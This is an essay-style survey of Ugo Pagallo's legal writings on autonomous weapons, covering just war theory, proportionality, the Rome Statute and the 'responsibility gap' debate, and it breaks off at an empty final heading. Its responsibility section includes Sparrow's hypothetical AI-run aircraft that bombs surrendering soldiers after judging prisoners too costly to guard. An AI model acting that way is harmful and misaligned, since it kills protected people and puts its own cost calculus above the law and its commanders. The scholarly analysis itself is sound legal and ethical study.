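# Ugo Pagallo on Autonomous Weapons and Robots in War

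## Pagallo's writings on military robots and the legal ideas behind them

Ugo Pagallo is a legal philosopher at the University of Turin's law school. He studies how the law should treat robots and other artificial agents, including, since about 2010, robots in war. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Pagallo more often writes "robot soldier", meaning a military robot that can act beyond direct human control. He holds that these machines do not change the traditional just causes of war, and that commanders and political leaders are responsible for what the machines do. He also holds that states need an agreement under the United Nations on the conditions of their use.

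Pagallo is a lawyer with an interest in the history of ideas. He has published an intellectual biography of Leibniz, and his papers on robots also present Leibniz as the grandfather of AI and law. Still, he argues practically and has little patience for speculation about conscious machines. He prefers to ask which existing rule covers a case, and what to do if none does.

### The texts

Pagallo makes his case on military robots mainly in a 2011 article and a chapter of his 2013 book. The other texts supply a premise for that case or mention weapons while discussing another topic.

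The earliest of these writings, *Killers, fridges, and slaves* (Pagallo, 2011), is about robots in general. Pagallo sorts popular ideas of robots into three images. The killer comes from Isaac Asimov's fiction, and Pagallo includes robot soldiers and intelligent weapons in this image. The fridge comes from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who wrote that robots can do their tasks well with no more intelligence than a refrigerator. The slave comes from Roman law, which treated slaves as things but had to address the deals they made and the harm they did.

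Pagallo rejects the idea of the robot as a killer that can be guilty under criminal law. A robot has no intentions and no awareness of what it does, so a court cannot find it guilty. Punishing it would be pointless because it owes no debt to society and has no character to reform. But he also rejects treating the robot as a mere appliance, like a fridge, because a machine that learns from its surroundings can behave in ways even its designers did not expect, and it may act on somebody's behalf. He therefore asks lawyers to treat the robot as a new source of legal responsibility for human beings. War is only an example here, but his later view of commanders builds on this argument.

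Pagallo's article devoted to war, *Robots of Just War* (2011), came out the same year in an issue of *Philosophy & Technology* edited by John Sullins. It first covers contracts and liability for damage, then how robots affect causality, predictability and human guilt in criminal law, and finally robots in "just wars". The article's boldest claim is that legal systems will, for the first time, hold political and military authorities responsible for "what an artificial soldier autonomously decides to do". The claim is in the future tense and reads more as a forecast than as a report of any statute or verdict. Pagallo also promised to examine both the reasons for going to war and how it is fought.

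*The Laws of Robots* (2013) builds on the article and gives the fullest statement of Pagallo's position, in the third section of chapter three. The conclusion that robots leave the just causes of war unchanged comes from this book. Pagallo also distinguishes three ways the law might treat a robot: as a person with its own rights, as an agent that can make binding agreements, or as a source of responsibility for someone else. He places robot soldiers in the third category.

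Two years later, Pagallo (2015) turned from robots to attacks on computer networks in *Cyber force and the role of sovereign states in informational warfare*. Among other things, he worries that governments' online security programmes have put basic rights under strain. The main legal question is when a network attack counts as an armed attack, because that would entitle the victim to fight back in self-defence. If someone shut down a country's air traffic control by tampering with its software, the country could still be as badly off as after a conventional strike, even without physical damage or injuries. Pagallo thinks new technology in this field unsettles the rules on resorting to war, a stronger claim than he makes about robots.

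From 2016 on, Pagallo's general papers on AI treat weapons only in passing. *The Pros and Cons of Legal Automation* (2016), written with Durante, names autonomous lethal weapons as one of several hard cases. *Even Angels Need the Rules* (2016) argues that even perfectly moral robots would need law, and it discusses robot soldiers as a possible loophole in criminal law and as a subject for a treaty. The paper is useful for tracing his claims because it cites the 2011 article for both the call for an agreement and the question of whether lethal force should ever be fully automated.

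That same question opens an invited conference paper the next year. Pagallo (2017), in *From Automation to Autonomous Systems*, then leaves weapons behind, apart from some remarks on what "autonomy" means. He finds three meanings in use:

- A system is autonomous if it can change its own inner states without an outside stimulus, and so control its actions without direct human intervention.
- The British Ministry of Defence, in a 2011 note on unmanned aircraft, tied the word to a system "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction".
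- Some people liken machine autonomy to human autonomy, free will and moral agency included.

Pagallo calls the comparison with human autonomy "quite science fictional" and, in the same paper, cites the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which began in 2013, as a case of people adopting that comparison for political reasons. The campaign is a poor example, because its members object to weapons that pick targets and fire without meaningful human control, and a machine needs very little intelligence to do that.

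The last text in the series, *Apples, oranges, robots* (Pagallo, 2018), is mostly about whether AI systems should count as legal persons. Pagallo notes that diplomats at the UN meetings on conventional weapons had been discussing robot soldiers as a new source of responsibility for military and political authorities. He then sets criminal law and war aside and spends the rest of the paper on civil law. His argument about weapons appears in his work from 2011 and 2013.

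### The machines he had in view

In *The Laws of Robots*, Pagallo starts from how quickly the American military adopted ground robots. The force that invaded Iraq in 2003 had no unmanned ground systems. By the end of 2004 there were about 150, and a year later there were 2,400. The whole US inventory later passed 12,000.

Noel Sharkey, in *Killing Made Easy* (2012), gives the same figure of 150 for 2004 but puts the later total at 6,000 to 12,000, so Pagallo's last figure is at the top of his range. According to Sharkey, soldiers used the robots mainly to disrupt or set off improvised bombs and to look into caves and buildings where insurgents might be hiding. The first ground robot to injure or kill someone was the MARCbot, which was used mainly to look for explosives under cars. It was fairly cheap and looked like a toy truck with a camera on a stalk.

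Soldiers steered machines like these by remote control. The numbers reflect an army's demand for robots but provide almost no information about autonomy, the property that Pagallo's legal argument depends on.

A more recent case, Ukraine's drone attack on air bases deep inside Russia on 1 June 2025, comes closer. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, said afterwards that some of the drones lost their signal and flew on with nobody steering, using onboard AI to follow a route planned in advance. People had chosen the targets, so on a strict definition these drones only border on autonomous weapons.

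### Just war and the law of armed conflict

Just war theory is the tradition of argument about when people may go to war and how they may fight. Pagallo puts its age at two thousand years. Its two halves have Latin names. *Jus ad bellum* covers the resort to war, and *jus in bello* covers conduct once the fighting has begun. (Pagallo also writes *bellum iustum* for the one and *ius belli* for the other.)

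For much of modern history, lawyers had little use for *jus ad bellum*. After the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, sovereign states recognised no judge above themselves, and Thomas Hobbes held that the sovereign alone should decide when war served the public good. The Nuremberg trials of 1945 and 1946 ended the immunity of sovereigns, but according to Pagallo, just war became a popular subject among lawyers again only with the end of the Cold War and the Gulf War of 1991.

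The central text is now the United Nations Charter. Article 2(4) forbids states from threatening or using force against one another. A state may still use force to defend itself against an armed attack, and the Security Council may still authorise force to keep or restore the peace.

Just war writers also require that a competent authority declare the war, with a right intention and a reasonable prospect of success, and only as a last resort. The good the war achieves must also be proportional to the evil of waging it. Pagallo's example of a disproportionate war is the 1969 "Soccer War" between El Salvador and Honduras, which he treats as a massive war over a trivial wrong. The example is a little unfair, since a serious dispute over land and migration underlay the war.

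The first duty on the battlefield is distinction, which means that fighters may attack only combatants and military objectives. Pagallo and many philosophers call this "discrimination". The doctrine of double effect limits this duty, because it can excuse harm to civilians that an attacker foresees but does not intend. A second kind of proportionality applies to the fighting rather than the war as a whole. Pagallo takes it to mean that force must be no greater than its military goal requires. Treaty law instead forbids attacks in which the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. An attack could meet Pagallo's test but fail the treaty's if it used the least force that would achieve its goal and still killed far too many civilians for what it gained.

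The legal counterpart of *jus in bello* is international humanitarian law, the treaties and customary rules that limit how armed conflict is fought. Pagallo lists three bodies of treaty law:

- The Hague Conventions of 1907 restrict the means and methods of warfare.
- The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 protect wounded and sick soldiers, the shipwrecked, prisoners of war, and civilians.
- The two Additional Protocols of 1977 add to that protection, one for international conflicts and the other for civil wars. The first also spells out distinction and the precautions an attacker must take.

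The United States has never ratified the first Protocol, though it accepts many of its rules as customary law. None of these treaties mentions robots.

Pagallo bases this on a more general scheme of four ways to relate law to force, including war. The first opposes them, as Hobbes did when he contrasted the state of nature with civil society. The second makes force the foundation of law, as Thrasymachus does in Plato's *Republic* when he calls justice the advantage of the stronger. The third, held by the jurist Hans Kelsen, treats force as an instrument of law, since a legal order backs its commands with physical sanctions. The fourth treats force as an object of law, which rules permit, limit or forbid. Pagallo's work on just war deals with the last two. A state that fights for a just cause uses war to enforce a right, and the rules of battle regulate what its soldiers may do.

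### Plain cases, hard cases and the "no new issues" thesis

How much of this law has to change because of robots? Pagallo's answer depends on a distinction between plain and hard cases.

In a plain case, lawyers agree on the result however new the technology is. The technology may not affect the rules, or it may make them somewhat harder to apply while lawyers can still reach a clear answer through analogy and the principles of the legal system. In a hard case, competent lawyers disagree. Pagallo traces their disagreement to the meaning of the terms, the way the terms relate to one another in legal reasoning, or the principles at stake. A robot soldier could produce all three kinds of disagreement. Lawyers could disagree about whether an officer who switches on a machine in the morning "attacks" whatever it fires at in the afternoon and, if so, when the officer had to distinguish soldiers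 from civilians. They could also disagree about whether some principle requires a human being to make that judgement in person.

Legal philosophers also disagree about how to resolve a hard case. Ronald Dworkin held that there is a uniquely right answer, which a jurist can reach by finding the principles that fit the established law and show it in its best light. H. L. A. Hart thought that a hard case raises something new and calls for a reasonable compromise between conflicting interests. Pagallo applies both views to the automation of lethal force without formally choosing between them. But the precedents he chooses, the agreements on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and on computer crime, look much more like Hart's compromises than Dworkin's right answers.

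Pagallo sets out to test the thesis that military robots raise no new legal issues. He quotes a version of it from Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. Alston wrote in 2010 that a missile fired from a drone is no different from any other common weapon, and that the legal question is always whether its specific use complies with humanitarian law.

Alston's point is persuasive for drones, because a pilot operates the drone remotely and a commander gave the order. The rules of distinction and proportionality apply to that pilot as they would to a gunner. The point less obviously applies to a weapon that selects its own targets, because the person whose judgement the rules address may have made that judgement hours before the weapon fires.

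Pagallo's premises suggest another way the thesis could fail. Humanitarian law can cover a new weapon without naming it, since its rules apply to attacks by any means. Criminal law is less flexible because it rests on the principle of legality, which holds that there is no crime or punishment without a law defining the crime. Pagallo stresses that courts may not fill such a gap by analogy, though they often do so in civil law. An attack by a robot soldier could therefore be plainly unlawful under the old rules of war even though prosecutors had no offence to charge anyone with.

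## Whether robots change when war is just and how it may be fought

Whether an attack by a robot soldier was wrong depends on the rules for starting wars and the rules for fighting them. A court has to know this before it can ask who should answer for the attack. *The Laws of Robots* covers both sets of rules and connects them in a way that creates a problem for Pagallo's own conclusion.

### The decision to go to war

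The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2008 that robots could make wars easier to start. A democratic government needs public support for a war, and much of the debate is about how many soldiers will die. Robots would reduce that number. Blanchard and Taddeo (2022), in *Autonomous weapon systems and jus ad bellum*, quote Asaro's fear that robotic soldiers "will make it easier for leaders to take an unwilling nation into war".

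In an interview, *Military Robots and Just War Theory*, Asaro (2010) gave the example of American drone strikes in Pakistan, a country with which the United States was not at war. Without drones, the United States would have had to get Pakistan's open consent, extend the Afghan war across the border, commit an act of war against Pakistan, or risk losing pilots and commandos on covert raids. Drones let it avoid all of these. People steered them remotely, so their political advantage came from having nobody on board rather than from autonomy.

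Pagallo replies that self-defence, right intention, last resort and a reasonable prospect of success mean the same thing whether soldiers or machines fight. He adds that robots are not unusual in lowering the threshold for war, since every major advance in weapons has done so.

Pagallo seems to be right that robots do not change what the conditions for a just war mean. Blanchard and Taddeo defend much the same view of last resort. They argue that a leader who goes to war without properly trying the alternatives acts unjustly with or without robots, and that the fault is the leader's. But Asaro feared that leaders would break the rules more often, which could happen even if the rules stay the same.

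The appeal to history is an even weaker answer to Asaro. If each new weapon made war easier to start, that is evidence for his worry. The appeal only works against someone who wants to ban robots for this reason but allow other weapons. Wood (2022) makes this argument in detail in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Force Short of War*. Anyone who objects to autonomous weapons because they make winning easier should also object to artillery and aircraft, and the objection that they save soldiers' lives would apply equally to body armour and field medics.

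That is a fair point about consistency, but it ignores differences of degree. Soldiers in body armour still die, and their government has to explain why, whereas a government that sent only machines might have no such deaths to explain.

Wood also doubts that casualties restrain states very much. The United States could conquer the Bahamas with almost no American deaths and doesn't, while Russia has kept fighting in Ukraine despite terrible losses. Yet Wood then gives an example of casualties restraining a state. Nineteen American soldiers died on a peacekeeping mission in Somalia in 1993, and Wood argues that those deaths were why nobody had the political will a year later to stop the genocide in Rwanda, where the killers murdered at least 500,000 people in about a hundred days. Wood takes this to show that the extra wars would be almost exclusively humanitarian. But if a few deaths can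 keep a democracy out of a good war, they can presumably keep it out of a bad one too.

The survey evidence on public opinion is mixed. In *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, Walsh and Schulzke asked whether putting fewer soldiers at risk encourages war, and early experiments of this kind found that people were more willing to support an attack by drones than by ground troops. But leaders may choose drones when ground fighting would be especially dangerous, so people who read about a drone strike may be imagining a different sort of conflict. When later experimenters told people that the weapon had been chosen because of the weather, support was about the same for drones and ground troops.

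Gartzke (2019), in *Blood and robots*, reaches a conclusion like Asaro's without relying on public opinion. In bargaining theories of war, enemies often fight because they disagree about who would win or how much each side is willing to suffer. Fighting settles the disagreement, so they can then make a deal. A battle between machines shows who has the better machines, but because few people die, it shows much less about what either side would endure. Gartzke therefore expects conflicts to become more frequent and less decisive. He also expects a stronger temptation to attack civilians, since an attacker who wants to coerce an enemy still has to hurt somebody. This is a prediction from theory, because nobody has yet fought a war without human combatants. If it is correct, robots would affect war in a way that gunpowder and aircraft did not, since those weapons still put their users in danger.

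More frequent wars could also cancel out any improvement in how armies fight them. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) makes this warning, arguing that autonomous weapons could damage global stability even if they kill fewer civilians than human soldiers do. If they halved the civilian deaths in each war but doubled the number of wars, the total would stay the same.

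The usual conditions for a just war are poorly suited to this problem, because a government applies them to one war at a time. *Jus ante bellum*, a newer branch of just war theory that covers preparation for war, suits it better. Regan and Davidovic accept that a state may keep an army, but they take up Harry van der Linden's suggestion that it must prepare for war in ways that minimise the risk of unjust wars and unjust fighting. On this view, even if Pagallo is right that last resort means what it always did, a government can do wrong by buying weapons that will tempt it, or its successors, to ignore the rule.

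A machine that starts a war is a harder case for Pagallo. Phillips (2021), in *The Automation of Authority*, imagines a system that a state leaves on guard in peacetime. It detects a threat from an armed group abroad and attacks before any official can react. Normally a state has the proper authority to decide on war, but here the government finds out afterwards. Phillips considers the reply that the state authorised the system in advance, but notes that citizens would have no chance to veto the particular war fought in their name. The scenario is speculative, and it does not affect robots that a government sends into a war it has already chosen. But it suggests that Pagallo's conclusion depends on people continuing to decide whether to go to war.

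### Whether a machine can follow the rules of battle

The best-known plan for a law-abiding robot soldier comes from Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Arkin thinks robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than people do, partly because a robot has no need to shoot first to save itself. In his design, the robot has to do five things:

1. It attacks people only as combatants, and only as the rules of engagement allow. (These are a military's own orders on when and how its forces may use force.)
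2. It returns fire in proportion to the attack.
3. It actively tries to minimise harm to civilians.
4. If it cannot tell whether someone is a combatant, it manoeuvres to find out more.
5. It recognises surrender and holds prisoners until human soldiers take over.

The duty to minimise harm is stricter than the ordinary doctrine of double effect. It follows the philosopher Michael Walzer, who thought that soldiers must accept some risk to themselves to reduce even the harm they do not intend. It is easier to expose a robot to that risk than to expose a soldier.

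To enforce the rules, Arkin adds a component called the "ethical governor", which predicts the consequences of a planned attack and blocks it if someone would die wrongfully. His essay *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* describes a prototype tested in simulation and calls the work "baby steps".

Pagallo objects that distinction and proportionality depend too much on context for anyone to write them into a machine. Asaro's interview contains a good example from Afghanistan, where nearly every household kept a gun and people who heard shooting in the street naturally came out armed. The rules of engagement let American commandos shoot armed civilians who seemed to pose a threat, and the commandos killed many who had no interest in fighting them. A soldier needs to understand the place and its people to tell such civilians from insurgents.

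The example also supports the opposite view, though. The human commandos had a strong interest in staying alive. A robot that followed Arkin's fourth rule could have waited to see what the man with the gun did next.

Proportionality is a harder requirement for robots to meet. Asaro gives the example of bombing a military installation next to a school. Someone has to weigh the risk to the children against the value of the target, and Asaro denies that an algorithm can establish either value for itself. A program could compare two numbers, but people would have to supply them. So a robot that appears to apply the law would be applying its designers' interpretation of it, settled long before the battle. Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, argues similarly that developers of military software in general build legal interpretations and value judgments into it in peacetime,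 and that these can lead to violations once a war begins.

Marcus Schulzke, whose article appeared in the same 2011 issue of *Philosophy & Technology* as Pagallo's, was more optimistic. He conceded that robots would make mistakes, but pointed out that they are free of most of the impairments that affect human judgement in battle. He suggested handling the problem of context by programming robots to fire only at the most clearly hostile targets.

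This lowers the demand on the machine considerably. A robot that must read every situation as well as a good officer will probably fail, but one that only has to recognise obvious cases and otherwise do nothing might satisfy the duty of distinction. It would also let many real enemies go, which an army might not tolerate for long. Caution doesn't help with the school either, because a rocket launcher in the playground is clearly hostile and the robot still has to decide whether destroying it is worth the danger to the children.

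Schulzke himself advised against using robots in counterinsurgency, because they might alienate the local population and escalate the fighting. This was a large exception, since the United States was fighting a counterinsurgency in Afghanistan when his article appeared in 2011.

The technical side of the argument has since changed more than the legal side. In 2011, the dispute was largely about whether programmers could turn the laws of war into explicit rules. Modern systems learn from examples, and a language model can respond to a description of a situation that no programmer foresaw. Researchers can therefore test how well a machine handles context. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), for example, introduces a benchmark that scores the legal and moral risk in language models' choice of targets, using norms drawn mainly from the first Additional Protocol. A model that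 did well on such tests would weaken Pagallo's objection, at least for the kinds of cases the tests include.

Weapons can also fail at much simpler tasks that require no subtle moral judgement. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries in automatic mode shot down a British Tornado and an American F-18 after mistaking them for missiles. These failures are a good argument for the duty to test robots before use, which Pagallo also defends.

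Some of the difficulty predates AI. Bell (2025), in a paper for a US Army War College fellowship, finds recurring problems with discrimination and proportionality in unrestricted submarine warfare, anti-personnel landmines and "signature" drone strikes, in which the attacker targets people for their pattern of behaviour without knowing who they are. These problems have not reduced demand for autonomous weapons. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's deputy prime minister, told the *Guardian*, "We strive for full autonomy" (quoted in *Militaries are going autonomous but will AI lead to new wars*).

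Better machines would not settle the legal question. Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, argues that distinction, proportionality and military necessity already implicitly require human judgement. If he is right, a robot that selected and attacked people without that judgement would be unlawful even if it never made a mistake. Governments have not agreed on this, which makes it a hard case in Pagallo's sense. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025, whereas NATO's principles for military AI set a standard of "appropriate levels of judgment and care". An officer who thinks carefully before launching a weapon might meet NATO's standard but still have too little control to satisfy the 42 states.

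### How the fighting can spoil a just cause

Just war theory usually keeps the decision to fight separate from the conduct of the fighting. Soldiers can behave well in an unjust war and commit crimes in a just one. Pagallo connects the two through proportionality, which applies to both. The first form, P1, weighs the good of the whole war against its evil, and the second, P2, forbids more force than a military goal requires.

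An army that uses far too much force can make the whole war disproportionate, because the evil of waging a war includes everything the armies do. But restraint cannot make a futile war proportionate. It limits the evil but adds nothing to the good, and even a small number of deaths is too many if the war can achieve nothing.

Pagallo's example is a simulated nuclear war between India and Pakistan in which each side drops fifty bombs and 20 million people die. Suppose one side had been defending itself against an invasion. Self-defence is the clearest just cause, and the invasion would still be wrong however the victim responded. But the war would fail P1, because it is hard to think of anything the defender could protect that would be worth 20 million lives.

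The example fits P1 better than P2. If a general needed a nuclear bomb to destroy a deeply buried missile base, the bomb would be no more force than the goal required. The strike would satisfy P2 as Pagallo defines it, but the war could still fail P1 because of the total number of deaths. The treaty rule on excessive harm to civilians would prohibit many more such strikes than P2 would. Even so, the International Court of Justice could not decide in 1996 (Pagallo writes 1997) whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons when its survival was at stake.

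Roff (2015), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Jus Ad Bellum Proportionality*, uses the same connection against autonomous weapons. In Roff's scenario, one state threatens another without justification, and the victim responds with autonomous weapons alone. None of its soldiers is in danger, so the response looks proportionate. Roff objects that this counts only the first round. A state has to add up the benefits *b* and the harms *h* at every stage *T* of the conflict, and the total must not be negative:

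P = Σ [b(Tᵢ) − h(Tᵢ)] ≥ 0

Weighing a war's benefits against its harms means counting only the benefits connected to the just cause, but every foreseeable harm. A foreseeable economic slump would therefore count against a war, although a boom would not count in its favour.

Roff expects two harms to appear in the later rounds. First, people under attack by machines may conclude that the enemy does not think them worth risking a soldier for, and their hatred would make a negotiated peace less likely. Roff cites evidence that American drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia helped terrorist groups to recruit. Second, other states would start building autonomous weapons. Roff concludes that even the clearest war of self-defence would be disproportionate if the defender fought it with these weapons. Tragbar, in *The Challenge of Autonomous Weapons for War Termination*, likewise looks beyond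 the precision of each attack for moral costs.

Phillips answers that any imbalance of power breeds resentment, and that a victim of aggression does not have to fight on terms that suit the aggressor. These points seem right, but they only partly answer Roff. Roff has shown that a defender must count more harms than it might like to, but not that those harms are always decisive. A country facing massacre has a great deal to weigh against them. Blanchard and Taddeo add that nobody can reliably calculate the effects of one war on the next, which should make Roff less certain, along with anyone confident that robots will make wars more proportionate.

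Pagallo's claim that robots upset none of the just causes still holds despite these arguments, but it covers only the reasons for fighting, such as self-defence. Robots neither add to these reasons nor remove any. P1 is a separate condition. By Pagallo's account, the way a state fights can determine whether it may act on a just cause, so the choice of weapons is part of the decision to go to war. Nuclear weapons, for example, changed which wars a state could justly fight without changing the list of just causes.

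## Who is responsible for what a robot soldier does

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argued that if a sufficiently autonomous weapon carried out an unlawful attack, a court could have no one to try, because nobody could fairly be blamed for what the machine did. Much of the later debate starts from this argument.

### Why Sparrow finds nobody to blame

Sparrow imagines an aircraft, run by an advanced AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have put down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The aircraft has identified them correctly, and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes trial, so Sparrow asks who should stand trial for the aircraft's attack.

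The programmers are the obvious people to blame if they were careless. But if they warned the army that the system sometimes picks the wrong target, the army took on the risk by using it. A machine that learns from experience will also do things its programmers could neither predict nor control. Sparrow thinks blaming the programmers for these actions would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

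Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do with artillery, where whoever orders a barrage accepts that some shells will land off target. Sparrow agrees that this works for the weapons of 2007. But if a machine really chooses its own targets, as a shell does not, the officer's orders influence the choice without determining it, and at some point it becomes unfair to punish the officer for the result.

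The last candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow assumes that punishment must make the offender suffer, and in a way that would trouble us if we later found that we had punished the wrong one. He doubts that any machine will ever be able to suffer in this way. One that could would be a moral person, so sending it into battle would be no better than sending a human soldier, and there would be little point in building it.

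Sparrow's argument rests on a view about respect. He writes that killing people when nobody can answer for their deaths treats them "like vermin", and that their families are entitled to know who was responsible and why. An army could give the families an answer by always blaming the commander, but that would sometimes be unjust to the commander.

Sparrow compares robots to child soldiers. Children make their own decisions, so the adults who send them into battle do not fully control them, but the children are too young to be fully responsible. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, use the same comparison to argue against him. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in Uganda and neighbouring countries, and Simpson and Müller have no doubt that Kony and his lieutenants are responsible for the killings that followed. It is negligent to give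 a dangerous task to someone who is not competent to do it, just as it is negligent to give a learner driver the keys and stay at home.

Their reply works whenever the people in charge knew, or should have known, that the machine was unfit for the task. It works less well for an officer who had good reason to trust the machine. That officer's case differs from Kony's, since Kony had no such excuse and wanted the killings.

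Other replies rely on the structure of armies. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke argues that the military chain of command already distributes responsibility, so there is no need to find one person who controlled everything. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high standing accepts responsibility for whatever the machines do. This may satisfy Sparrow's idea of respect, since he asks only that someone accept responsibility or be capable of bearing it. But it would not satisfy a criminal court, because promising to take the blame does not establish a guilty mind.

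### Pagallo's division of responsibility

Pagallo approaches the question as a lawyer, noting that a crime normally requires both an outward act (*actus reus*) and a guilty state of mind (*mens rea*), and that a robot can supply only the act. The Solicitors Journal's *Exterminate, exterminate* adds that the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, covers only natural persons. The statute would therefore exclude robots even if a country made them legal persons.

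In *Crimes*, the third chapter of *The Laws of Robots*, Pagallo (2013) concludes that people must answer for what robot soldiers do. The makers are responsible if a robot goes outside its set parameters, and commanders and political authorities are responsible if its use is illegal, whatever the robot "decides". Pagallo also holds that if an army deploys robots without the testing they need, the harm they cause should count as a war crime or a crime against humanity.

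A court can read the specification and the orders, and ask whether the machine worked as it should and whether anyone could lawfully use it in that way. It doesn't need to know whether the aircraft freely chose to bomb the surrendering soldiers. Philip Alston's remark that a drone's missile is legally like any other weapon supports this approach, because it focuses on how people use the weapon.

But a learning machine could kill civilians while staying within its parameters, on a mission that was lawful when the commander ordered it. In that case, neither the rule for makers nor the rule for commanders applies.

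Pagallo sorts such cases with a more general scheme, a grid that combines three rules on liability with his three ways of treating a robot in law. The law can give people immunity for the harm, as when a soldier lawfully kills an enemy. It can hold them strictly liable, however careful they were. Or it can hold them liable only if they were personally at fault, through intent or negligence. Pagallo has already placed robot soldiers among the sources of responsibility for others, so he only has to choose between immunity, strict liability and fault.

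Pagallo's rule for commanders looks closest to strict liability, because he doesn't mention what they knew. In his 2011 article, he forecasts that legal systems will hold leaders responsible for whatever an artificial soldier decides, which also looks like strict liability.

Yet Pagallo also fears that people will escape criminal responsibility for harm done by robots. To prove negligence, the prosecution has to show that someone failed to guard others against harm that a reasonable person would have foreseen, and that this failure caused the harm. Both are difficult to prove when a robot's behaviour depends on what it has learned. If no existing offence fits, the principle of legality stops the court from stretching one to cover the case.

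*Even Angels Need the Rules* gives an example from business. In 2014 a venture capital firm announced that it had put a program called Vital on its board to help choose investments. If a bad evaluation by such a program led to a fraudulent bankruptcy, Pagallo argues, the human directors might be guilty of an offence connected with the bankruptcy but not of fraud, because none of them had the state of mind that fraud requires. The military equivalent would be an officer who was plainly careless but never intended to attack civilians. A court might convict the officer of carelessness but have nobody to convict of a war crime.

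Strict liability would close the gap, but Pagallo warns that the more effective it is, the less people can test their robots. Without tests, nobody has the data to say what was foreseeable. He recommends special zones like those Japan has opened since 2003, where developers can test robots among the public under relaxed rules. The point about data also applies to weapons, though no sensible government would test an armed drone among the public. Test results show what a commander could have foreseen, so a duty to test would make negligence easier to prove and accidents less likely.

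### The case of the civilian bus

Suppose an army sends an autonomous drone to patrol a road and destroy armoured vehicles, but it hits a bus and kills thirty civilians. How this happened determines who is responsible and whether the International Criminal Court could convict them.

In the simplest version, the commander knows that the drone mistakes buses for troop carriers and sends it out on market day to frighten people off the road. The drone is only the commander's weapon, as a rifle would be. Sending it out is personal fault in Pagallo's scheme and a war crime under the Rome Statute. Article 30 of the statute normally requires intent and knowledge, and people intend a result if they mean to cause it or know that it will occur in the ordinary course of events.

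Suppose that the commander chose the area carefully, but a programming error makes the drone attack any long, hot vehicle. Pagallo would look to the drone's makers for responsibility. They may well have to pay compensation, and a national court might convict a careless engineer of manslaughter. The International Criminal Court almost certainly could not convict the engineer, who never intended anyone's death, and it cannot try companies. Human Rights Watch (2015), which campaigns against these weapons, argues that it would usually be unreasonable to punish programmers or manufacturers, who might neither intend nor foresee the harm.

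If the defence ministry rushed the drone to the front and nobody checked whether it could tell a bus from a troop carrier, Pagallo thinks the deaths should count as a war crime. But the people who skipped the tests did not know that the drone would hit a bus; they took the risk that it might. Paola Gaeta, in the Graduate Institute's *Robots and Criminal Responsibility*, notes that a commander who uses an autonomous weapon is usually in the same position, accepting the risk that the machine will choose wrongly without intending to commit a crime. Under Article 30, ignorance could therefore help the defence, even if it resulted from skipping the tests.

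At least one international court has been less demanding. In 2003 the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, over the shelling and sniping of civilians in Sarajevo. The trial judges held that a reckless attack on civilians could be a crime, but a negligent one could not. A commander who used the drone after engineers had warned that it needed testing might count as reckless. Pagallo's proposal therefore has some support in existing law if it covers only reckless deployment, but almost none if it means strict liability, which *Constructing Electronic Liability for International Crimes* describes as so far "anathema to international criminal justice".

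Article 28, on command responsibility, comes closest to what Pagallo wants. Military commanders are guilty if they knew or should have known about crimes by forces under their control and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is close to a standard of negligence. But the article covers a commander's failure to deal with somebody else's crime, and Human Rights Watch points out that a robot lacks the mental state to commit one. *War Torts* likewise concludes that if war crimes require wilful action, autonomous weapons cannot currently commit them. The Statute also forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy, which is part of the principle of legality that worries Pagallo. A court that treated a drone as a guilty subordinate would come close to violating that principle.

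Political leaders would be even harder to convict. Under Article 28, civilian superiors are responsible only if they knew about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. A minister who never asked about the tests might escape conviction, although Pagallo wants political authorities held responsible alongside commanders.

His suggestion that the deaths could be a crime against humanity is weaker still. Article 7 requires a widespread or systematic attack directed against a civilian population, in line with the policy of a state or organisation, and an accused who knows of that attack. One untested drone that hits a bus by mistake falls far short of this. If a government kept sending untested drones over towns after seeing the results, prosecutors could argue that civilians had become the real target. But their case would rest on the policy of attacking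 civilians, and the lack of testing would only be evidence of that policy.

Finally, suppose everyone behaves well. The engineers tested the drone thousands of times around buses, and the commander used it only in approved conditions. But this bus had an overheating engine and a load of scrap metal on its roof, and the drone's sensors misidentified it as a troop carrier. Nobody intended the deaths or could reasonably have foreseen them, so anyone could be held liable only under strict liability.

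Simpson and Müller accept, within limits, that nobody may be to blame for a death caused by a killer robot. Engineers build a bridge to a "tolerance level", the degree of reliability it ought to have. If the kind of rain that comes once in 300 years sweeps the bridge away, nobody is to blame, because a stronger bridge would have wasted resources. Simpson and Müller think killer robots can have a tolerance level too, and they imagine one that lets a robot attack one non-combatant for every hundred combatants. They would still blame officials who failed to regulate the robot, engineers who built it badly and soldiers who used it outside its limits. But if all of these people did their jobs, nobody would be to blame for the non-combatant's death.

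They attach two conditions. The robots must put civilians on the enemy side at less risk than an all-human force would, and the risk must be as low as technologically feasible. The civilians would then benefit, as villagers benefit from a dam that might burst but meanwhile prevents worse floods.

It would be difficult to check whether a robot met the first condition. The international lawyer Marta Bo, in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* ("AWS" means autonomous weapon systems), points out that statistics on human targeting errors are lacking. Without them, nobody can disprove an army's claim that its robots are safer than its soldiers.

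### The responsibility of the state

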